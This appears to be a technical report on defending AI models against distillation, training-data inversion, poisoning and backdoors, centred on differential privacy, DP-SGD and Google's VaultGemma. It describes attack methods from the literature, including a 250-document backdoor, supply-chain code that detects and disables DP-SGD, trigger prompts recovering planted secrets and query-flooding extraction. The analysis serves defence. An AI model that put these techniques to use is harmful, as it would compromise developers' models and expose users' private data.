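Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in refusing requests in a few dangerous fields and in detecting suspicious groups of requests. They cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions defeated one rival's attempt to copy its cybersecurity ability. Refusals can't protect general coding skill in the same way, because customers pay for help with coding.

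### The dispute over harm

CNAS considers distillation a strategic threat because it saves Chinese developers computing power, which export controls have made scarce. Once one company has copied an ability and released its model, others can also distil that model freely. CNAS argues that firms in a highly competitive market would not run such elaborate distillation campaigns if they brought no benefit. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts".

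Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, agrees that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, because their engineers are also inventive. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". A thief who wants the whole model needs the weights, and Toner warns against focusing on distillation and neglecting hacking, dishonest employees and leaks of research ideas.

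They disagree mostly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. CNAS concedes that a direct measurement would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which might be the easiest abilities to distil or just the ones their developers care most about. CNAS holds that policymakers can't wait for complete information. In April 2026, a White House memorandum described the campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Toner prefers measures that also help against other misuse, such as sharing information about threats, and fears that heavy restrictions would drive away legitimate customers.

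The other alleged harm is that a copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on repairs to vulnerable software may learn how to attack such software without inheriting the teacher's refusals, classifiers or user monitoring, so even a partial copy could be harmful.

The British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it scored 32.2% on a benchmark for exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Moonshot did copy American models, it did not copy them well enough to match their performance. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work. We can't tell from these tests how much of that ability came from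 distillation, and a developer that trained a model without distillation could leave out the safeguards just as easily.

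## Differential privacy: the guarantee, the training method and the cost

Differential privacy limits how much a single file in the training data can influence a model. Suppose a developer trains a coding model twice by the same procedure, once with a customer's file and once without it. If nobody can reliably tell the two models apart, the file can't have influenced the model much.

### The definition

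Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Let $M$ be the training procedure, which makes random choices and so produces a different model each time. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability over the random choices in training. $S$ could be the set of all models that complete a certain line of code with the customer's password. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so a record can't make an outcome much more or much less likely.

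The number $\varepsilon$ sets the factor by which one record can change a probability. For $\varepsilon=2$ the factor is about 7.4. If training without the file would produce a password-revealing model once in a million runs, training with it does so at most 7.4 times in a million, plus $\delta$. The factor is about 3,000 for $\varepsilon=8$ and about 10 trillion for $\varepsilon=30$.

The number $\delta$ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record with probability $\delta$ and otherwise ignored the data would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$. With a billion records and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, it would publish one record on average. Developers therefore try to keep $\delta$ no larger than one divided by the number of records, and preferably much smaller.

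The limit holds for any attack, even by someone who has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset. But it covers only what the model learns from one record. A medical model may still infer a patient's illness from their symptoms, because it learned the connection from other patients. *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of clinics that train a model together on their agents' request logs. The guarantee limits the effect of any one request but doesn't hide a clinic's overall mix of cases.

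### Later use and repeated records

Anything computed from a differentially private model keeps the same guarantee, provided the computation doesn't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. The developer can compress the model, fine-tune it on public text or let users query it any number of times without changing $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$.

The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same information. Suppose $D_0$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ each differ from the next by one record. Applying the definition twice gives

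$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Group privacy extends the guarantee to $k$ records by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and multiplying $\delta$ by $1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is 7.4 for a password in one record and 1.2 million for a password in seven. With 13 records, the multiplied $\delta$ exceeds 1, so the bound is above any possible probability and gives no guarantee. Tighter calculations exist for the usual training method, but protection still weakens with each copy.

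### Training with DP-SGD

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. The program averages these gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A single unusual example can dominate the average, so DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits each example's share and adds noise. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the version that most later work builds on. Each update has four steps:

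1. Each of the $n$ records enters the batch independently with a small probability $q$.
2. The program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$, which gives $\bar g_i=g_i\min(1,\,C/\lVert g_i\rVert)$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise $z$ to the sum and divides by the expected batch size, which gives $\hat g=(\sum_i\bar g_i+z)/(qn)$. The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
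4. It uses $\hat g$ to update the weights as in ordinary training.

Take a model with only two weights, a limit of $C=1$, noise with $\sigma=1$ and an expected batch of three:

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| C | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the random noise happens to be (0.6, −0.3), the sum becomes (0.9, 0.9), and dividing by three gives (0.3, 0.3). With a step size of 0.1, weights of (2, 1) move to (1.97, 0.97). Ordinary training would have used the plain average, (−0.9, 3.87), which is large mostly because of example C. Removing C would change the sum by a vector of length 10 without clipping but only length 1 with it, and noise of about that size makes the smaller change hard to notice.

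The amount of noise added to the summed gradients doesn't depend on the batch size, so averaging over a larger batch leaves less noise in the result. In a model with $m$ weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of roughly $\sqrt{m}\,\sigma C/(qn)$. For a billion weights, $C=1$ and $\sigma=0.6$, this is about 19 with a batch of 1,000 but only 0.04 with a batch of 500,000. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1, so with the smaller batch the noisy gradient would be almost entirely noise.

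Every update uses the private data again and adds to the total privacy loss, which a program called an accountant tracks. Adding up a separate $\varepsilon$ for each of 100,000 updates would give a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues devised a much tighter calculation, which also takes into account that any given record is missing from most batches and that an attacker doesn't know which ones. The result depends on $q$, $\sigma$, $\delta$ and the number of updates, but not on $C$, because the noise grows in proportion to $C$.

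DP-SGD protects the training data even from someone who has a copy of the model's weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that a deployed model usually exposes only its outputs. A developer who never releases the weights therefore gives up model quality to defend against an attacker with more access than its customers have.

### What counts as one record?

The definition leaves the developer to decide what a record is, and $\varepsilon$ means little without that choice. It could be a sequence of tokens, a document, everything from one user, or an agent's whole session. Suppose a programmer has used a coding agent for 200 sessions, and the developer splits the log of each into 30 sequences for training. If the developer advertises $\varepsilon=1$, basic group privacy gives these values:

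| Unit for which ε = 1 | ε for one sequence | ε for one session | ε for the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Session | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| User | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A document-level guarantee would cover a long source file that spans several sequences, but not a password copied into many files. Even a user-level guarantee weakens if twenty engineers paste the same team password into their sessions.

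Real users contribute very unequal amounts of data. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used emails from the energy company Enron, where the median sender wrote two training records and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A per-record guarantee therefore protects the heaviest users least.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways to protect every user equally. The first keeps at most $k$ records per user and applies group privacy. The second averages the gradients of each user's sampled records and clips that average, so that each user counts as one record. With the first method and ten emails per sender, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 28.5 on held-out emails at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 19.5 without differential privacy. On book summaries, where each book was treated as one user, perplexity was 27.0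 with differential privacy and 25.6 without. The increase in perplexity at the same $\varepsilon$ therefore varies greatly with the data.

Reinforcement learning needs its own unit of privacy, such as the problem the model is given. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one problem, and training rewards those that beat the group's average. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, note that clipping each answer's gradient separately to norm $C$ would let a problem with $G$ answers change the sum by up to $GC$. They instead combine the answers' gradients and clip once, which limits the problem's influence to $C$ however many answers the model writes.

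For an agent, the whole session seems the natural unit to protect, because a secret read in one step often reappears in later ones. Some systems also apply differential privacy while the agent is running, by adding noise to its query results. The privacy loss then accumulates over the session's queries, and *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes accounting for the total as an open problem.

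### VaultGemma and the price of private pretraining

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was at the time the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If sampling for the training data selected a document several times, each copy counts as a separate record. Most documents appeared fewer than three times, but some appeared up to seven times. A sequence can also contain several short documents or part of a long one.

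Training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations. Without privacy, the same computation would have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters, under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

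Google chose this set-up using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than non-private training does. For a training run of $10^{22}$ operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy.

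Extra computation also stops helping after a point. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, but they also use each record more often, so training must add more noise to keep $\varepsilon$ the same. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and $\varepsilon=1$, McKenna and colleagues saw little benefit beyond about $10^{20}$ operations and 114 million parameters. They estimate that a billion-parameter model could need data from a billion people, even with a weaker privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon$ about 10. VaultGemma had enough records because its training counted each sequence as if it came from a different person.

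The technical report and Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, together give these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
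| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, describe this as the performance of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance, since it beats the 2019 model on only three of these six tests and is close to chance on the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge. None of the six tests measures tool use or long tasks, but a model this weak would be a poor choice for a coding agent.

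The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in factual recall, as one would expect from training that limits the effect of each sequence. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". DP-SGD suppresses rare but useful facts along with private details because it can't distinguish between them.

Private models can make false claims about facts they failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which is older than the articles and can't have trained on them, scored 39.1%. Training data alone doesn't explain the gap between VaultGemma and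 Gemma 3, because a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, though that model is twice VaultGemma's size.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small pretrained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. These thresholds don't carry over to pretraining, because the training set had only a few hundred sentences, and the noise is unusually damaging with so little data. VaultGemma was trained with a stricter $\varepsilon$ and still learned plenty of common facts.

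In return, VaultGemma memorises less. Google's researchers ran the standard 50-token test for verbatim recovery on about a million samples of training text. They found no exact copies and no copies that differed from the original by 10% or less. All the non-private Gemma models they tested had memorised some training text.

A random sample consists mostly of text that appears rarely. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

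This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which treats every copy as a separate record. Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how many copies it contained. Still, the two tests together show why a memorisation rate of zero on random samples is no evidence about whether a model has memorised a password that appears in dozens of code repositories.

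### Private fine-tuning of a public model

The model usually performs better if developers pretrain it normally on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private data. It has already learned its language and much else by then, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates. Developers often train only a LoRA adapter, which reduces the total noise because it is added to fewer weights. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, report that early work on models such as BERT and GPT-2 achieved "only modest drops in utility" this way.

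In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter code-completion model on the company's internal code. They had already pretrained the model on more than 4 trillion tokens of public code. On one measure of overlap with the correct code, the score rose from 69.3 to 74.8 with differentially private fine-tuning and to 75.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was relatively larger when a language model scored the output, with the score rising from 0.68 to 0.73 with private fine-tuning and to 0.75 with ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning thus achieved between 70% and 92% of the ordinary improvement, depending on the measure.

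The AUROC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.901 on the ordinary model to 0.606 on the private one. It is unclear how much of this drop is due to DP-SGD, because the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million. The researchers stopped the private model's training early to limit $\varepsilon$, and they didn't train an ordinary model on the same 80,000 examples. The final $\varepsilon$ was about 30, so the formal guarantee is extremely weak, and the evidence for privacy comes almost entirely from this one attack's lower AUROC.

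Reinforcement learning can work with a stricter guarantee. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\varepsilon=8$ for each problem and kept 85% and 90% of the non-private improvement on two sets of maths problems. On a test of common sense, where there was more to learn, they kept only 45%. When they repeated the private training without the reward signal, the model barely improved, so the improvement came from the rewards. The experiment used single questions with answers that a program can check, whereas a long agent session would put far more text into each record.

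Chakraborty and Gupta's system applies more directly to agents. It helps an agent with thousands of tools find the right one for each request. Examples of past requests make this easier but may be confidential, so several organisations use DP-SGD to fine-tune a model that writes artificial requests, and add these to a shared index of tools. Because of post-processing, the guarantee covers the whole index. In a simulation with $\varepsilon=4$, one version of the index listed a correct tool among its top five for 57.2% of requests, compared with 32.3% when that version used only the tools' documentation. Tools with no past requests became slightly harder to find.

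Their guarantee treats each request as a record, so it doesn't cover a user who sends many. Using one private release to choose the system's settings and then publishing a second from the same data would double $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The guarantee also requires the noise to stay secret. The published benchmark results have no guarantee because the researchers used public random seeds, so anyone could subtract the noise. This did no harm because language models had written the requests.

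It remains hard to teach a model new facts with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$, which was no better than before fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning did not harm what the model had learned in public pretraining. It may therefore be better suited to teaching an agent a company's coding style than details of the company's systems, which the agent can look up in its files anyway.

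### Is public data really public?

The guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether a model pretrained on web text should count as private. Web text can include personal information that people never meant to publish, or published for a different purpose. They warn that calling such models "private" could mislead people and damage trust in differential privacy.

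They also doubt that standard benchmarks show how well this approach works on sensitive data. Medical notes, for example, may look very different from anything on the web, so public pretraining might help less with them than with the benchmarks. The largest pretrained models help most, but few users can run them on their own machines, so a person may have to send private data to an outside company to use a "private" model.

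Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues make a similar argument for pretraining with DP-SGD. A model may have memorised someone's details before private fine-tuning begins, and the fine-tuning doesn't erase them. For example, if JetBrains' public training code contained a stranger's access key, private fine-tuning on the company's internal code wouldn't protect that key.

Private pretraining would cover the key if it appeared in only one sequence. If programmers had copied it into many repositories, a per-sequence guarantee like VaultGemma's would offer little protection, yet training would still require all the extra computation and reduce the model's quality just as much. Removing such keys from the data before training takes much less computation and reduces quality much less, but it works only for the keys the developer finds.

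## Differential privacy against each of the three attacks

Differential privacy is best suited to countering inversion, because it limits what a model reveals about individual training records, and that is the information an inversion attacker wants. It helps indirectly against poisoning by limiting the effect of each record the attacker adds. It does almost nothing against extraction, because the attacker wants what the model learned from all the records.

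### Guessing a secret

Suppose one training record contains a random six-digit code, and an attacker has the model's weights and every other record. If the developer had left that record out, the model would contain no information about the code, and a guess would be right one time in a million. Let $D_z$ be the dataset in which the code is $z$, $D_0$ the dataset without the record, and $G$ the attacker's guess. The attacker computes the guess from the model, so the guarantee applies to it:

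$$\Pr[G=z\mid D_z]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[G=z\mid D_0]+\delta$$

There are $N=10^6$ equally likely codes, and the probabilities $\Pr[G=z\mid D_0]$ add up to at most 1. Averaging over all the codes therefore gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{N}+\delta$$

For $\varepsilon=2$, this is about 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for an attacker who sends unlimited prompts and chooses each one after seeing the previous replies. Of the attacker's actions, only the number of final guesses affects the bound. If a login page allows ten attempts, the bound rises to 74 in a million.

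Differential privacy protects a secret with many possible values much better than a yes-or-no fact. At $\varepsilon=2$, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training data could be right up to 88% of the time. A random 128-bit access key in a single record would be safe even at the $\varepsilon$ of about 30 in JetBrains' experiment. The first term of the bound is then about $3\times10^{-26}$, so the remaining risk is essentially $\delta$.

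Passwords that people choose themselves are easier to guess than random ones, with or without the model. In a simulation by Che and colleagues with $\varepsilon=1$, four guesses at a predictable secret succeeded 41% of the time with the model and would have succeeded 35.5% of the time without it. For a random secret with 1,024 possible values, the success rate was 1%.

### Repeated secrets

If $k$ records contain the code, group privacy replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=2$ the limit on guessing a six-digit code rises quickly:

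| Records containing the code | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | No limit |

These figures leave out $\delta$, which adds very little at the value VaultGemma uses. By this calculation, if VaultGemma's training data included a document seven times, a six-digit code in it would have no guaranteed protection, even if the code appeared nowhere else. A longer secret would keep some guaranteed protection with more copies, but with no more than 12, because of the $\delta$ term.

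### Reconstruction bounds and measured leakage

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) extends the guessing argument to any kind of record and to partial success. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of producing an acceptable reconstruction without seeing the model. For a photo of a car, an acceptable reconstruction might get the number plate right and ignore the background. With $\delta=0$, the attacker's chance after seeing the model is at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. This bound explains why, in the paper's experiments on image classifiers, private training stopped reconstruction at values of $\varepsilon$ far too large to prevent membership inference.

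The bound is useless when the attacker has already narrowed the record down to a few candidates. With ten candidates and $\varepsilon=4$, it comes to 5.5, but a probability can never exceed 1. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, calculated a tighter limit directly from the training settings. For small image classifiers trained with $\varepsilon=4$, it was about 20% when each batch contained 1% of the data and 35% when each contained nearly all of it. Their best attack, which used every noisy gradient from training, came close, at about 15% and 32%. A developer who publishes only $\varepsilon$ therefore leaves out information that affects the risk. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) also computes a reconstruction bound from the noise and sampling settings.

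Measured leakage can be far below the theoretical bound. Che and colleagues used differential privacy to fine-tune a 410-million-parameter language model on text with planted secrets, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each secret. They extracted none of the secrets and found no measurable memorisation in any of the 28 settings, including many where the bound allowed almost any amount of leakage. Without differential privacy, the memorisation score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. The model was small, though, and Diwan and colleagues got VaultGemma to complete some repeated passages.

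Tests can also miss a secret that only an unusual prompt brings out. Che and colleagues planted such secrets in two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, without private training. A special trigger recovered them at least 98% of the time, but the prompt a standard test would use recovered none. The formal bound covers every prompt, including triggers that no tester would think of.

An attacker can use poisoning to make inversion easier. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) tested this on a small GPT-2 model. The target secret never ranked among the top 100 candidates under private training alone, but it ranked first when poisoning was added and the training noise was low. The noise needed to prevent this made the model unusable. The paper argues that DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the weights but not the shape of the loss surface, which is how the model's error varies around the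 secret. That explanation is doubtful because anyone with the weights can compute the loss surface, so the privacy guarantee covers it too. The definition of differential privacy also allows for an attacker who chose all the other records. More likely, $\varepsilon$ was too large at low noise, or the secret appeared in several records.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) examines a backdoor in a downloaded model that reveals the data its new owner fine-tunes it on. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with differential privacy greatly reduced the leak, but the loss of usefulness was too great for a practical defence, according to the paper. The fine-tuning set had only 5,000 maths problems, and the noise added for privacy does more damage with so little data.

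The guarantee also depends on the training code running as intended. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code that comes with a downloaded model and makes the model memorise secrets during fine-tuning. DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=4$ reduced the attack's success to zero, but the malicious code could detect DP-SGD and turn it off.

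### Limiting the effect of poison

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the same reasoning to an attacker who adds or changes $k$ records. Let $J$ be the average distance between the trained model and the attacker's goal, on any scale that is never negative. With $\delta=0$, changing one record can shrink $J$ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing $k$ records gives

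$$J(\text{poisoned data})\ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(\text{clean data})$$

To reduce $J$ by a factor of $\tau$, the attacker therefore needs at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ records. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at least two at $\varepsilon=2$.

For a backdoor, the useful quantity is the probability that training produces a backdoored model. If this is $P_0$ on clean data, then with $k$ poisoned records it is at most

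$$P_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents. If each document counts as one record and $\varepsilon=2$, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, so the bound gives no protection. Keeping the factor below 10 requires

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\ln 10}{250}\approx0.0092$$

VaultGemma already performs poorly at $\varepsilon=2$, so a useful language model with an $\varepsilon$ 200 times smaller is not a realistic prospect.

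The $\delta$ term doesn't depend on $P_0$, so the bound can exceed 1 even if $P_0$ is tiny because clean training would almost never produce the attacker's exact backdoor by chance. With VaultGemma's $\delta$ and 250 records, the $\delta$ term alone exceeds 1 once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.08. The attacker has more than 250 records if the developer counts each sequence as a record, since Souly and colleagues' documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, enough to fill 410 of VaultGemma's sequences.

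An attack can still fail when the bound gives no protection, but a rough calculation suggests that VaultGemma's noise wouldn't hide 410 poisoned sequences. The *VaultGemma* report lists 100,000 training updates and a noise multiplier of 0.61. In any one direction, the noise from all the updates adds up to a typical size of $0.61\sqrt{100{,}000}\,C$, or about $194C$, where $C$ is the clipping limit. Training used each sequence about four times, so a single sequence can contribute at most about $4C$, far less than the noise. If the gradients of all 410 poisoned sequences reached the limit and pointed the same way, they would contribute about $1{,}670C$, more than eight times the noise. Real gradients would line up less well, and gradients from the clean data might counteract them.

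### Clipping and noise in practice

In experiments, private training often hinders poisoning more than the bound guarantees. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simple models grew stronger as they poisoned more records, but never reached the theoretical limit. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to have unusually long gradients because they conflict with what the model has already learned. Clipping shortens these gradients, which likely explains the extra protection. In one case, poison gradients averaged 7.46 times the length of clean ones in ordinary training, but only 1.14 times with DP-SGD.

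For a model that sorts shoppers by their purchases, clipping and a little noise cut the success rate of attacks that add a single record from 47% to 9%, though the settings were too weak to give meaningful privacy. When the attacker could add more records, clipping alone left the success rate above 94%, although the average number of records needed rose from about one to more than five. Adding enough noise to lower the success rate to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by about three-quarters.

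*Amulet* (2025) reports a similar pattern. With 673 poisoned records, private training reduced the attack's success rate only to 50.2% and 54.7% in two settings. Accuracy fell by at most 2.0 percentage points for $\varepsilon=8$ and 7.6 for $\varepsilon=1$.

The noise can even help the attacker. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) found that DP-SGD weakened backdoors in image classifiers, but the effect depended heavily on the training settings. With strong noise, tight clipping and small updates, the model may hardly learn the normal images yet still learn the trigger, which is simple and appears repeatedly.

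Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Ordinary attacks use large gradients so that they need fewer poisoned examples, and clipping removes that advantage. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) therefore designs poison whose gradients stand out by their direction instead of their length. *HaS-Nets* (2020) gives the poisoned examples less extreme labels, so that their gradients are small enough to survive clipping. This attack succeeded 63% of the time against light noise, compared with 10–20% for ordinary attacks, but stronger noise reduced its success rate more than theirs. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), an attacker who knows the noise level simulates it while designing the poison, which recovers some of the lost effect.

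All these experiments used much simpler models than an agent's core model, so they don't show how much noise would stop an agent backdoor. Better bounds may also be possible, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) is one recent attempt to derive them.

No such bound helps against an attacker who controls the weights or the training process. If a company downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the company's fine-tuning records. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies language models that several organisations train together by sending updates to a central server. When the server was the attacker, the backdoor worked 100% of the time even under privacy-style noise strong enough to make the model much worse at its normal task.

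### A copy of a private model

The differential privacy guarantee does not cover extraction, because it compares two training runs and an extraction attack involves only one finished model. A model trained entirely on public text would have an $\varepsilon$ of zero for customers' private records, yet a rival could distil it as easily as any other model.

If a thief copies a model trained with differential privacy, the copy has the same privacy guarantee, because distillation is a form of post-processing. If the original limits the chance of guessing a customer's code to 7.4 in a million, the copy does too, provided the thief adds no other data about that customer. This protects the customer but not the developer, whose rival now has the model's abilities. Private training can make a model less worth stealing, but only by also making it less useful to paying customers.

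*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) tested differentially private training against an extraction attack on simple, interpretable classifiers. The training didn't prevent extraction because it had no significant effect on the classifiers' decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one answer and another. Adding noise to the explanations that accompanied the classifiers' answers could hinder the attack, but it did more damage to the explanations.

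### Noise in the answers

A developer can instead add noise to a model's answers. The best-known scheme is the boundary differentially private layer, for classifiers that answer yes or no. Many extraction attacks send inputs close to the decision boundary to find exactly where it lies. The layer leaves most answers alone but randomly reverses some of those near the boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the probability of reversing an answer as

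$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt{e^{2t}-1}}{2+2e^{t}}$$

Here $t$ sets the privacy of the boundary, not of the training records. At $t=0.01$, the layer reverses about 46% of answers near the boundary.

The correct answer is still slightly more common, so an attacker who could repeat one query about 540 times and take the majority answer would be right roughly 95% of the time. The server can prevent this by storing its first answer and returning it each time. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that without stored answers, the layer fails against a later extraction attack, which *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) identifies as a query-flooding attack. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that even in the original experiments, the extraction rate could approach 90%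 when the attacker sent many queries.

The scheme is a poor fit for generated text. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and someone can distill it without finding the boundaries between them. The student model learns from ordinary questions and good answers, many of them far from any boundary. When two tokens are almost equally likely, sampling already picks between them at random, and distillation still works. Stronger noise would have to change tokens the model is confident about, which could put a wrong file name or a broken command in a coding agent's output.

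### What the agent reads while it runs

Differentially private training doesn't protect the information in an agent's context, so even a model trained with $\varepsilon=0$ could copy a password from a configuration file into a public bug report.

Private inference applies differential privacy to the model's output while it runs. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, first label the sensitive tokens in the context. At each step, they run the model with and without those tokens and blend the two sets of next-token probabilities. In outline,

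$$p=\lambda\,p_{\text{with}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{without}}$$

where $\lambda$ is small enough to keep the result within a set distance of $p_{\text{without}}$. Suppose the first token of the password has a probability of 90% when the model sees the file and 0.01% when it doesn't. If the limit allows no token's probability to more than double, the blended probability is at most 0.02%.

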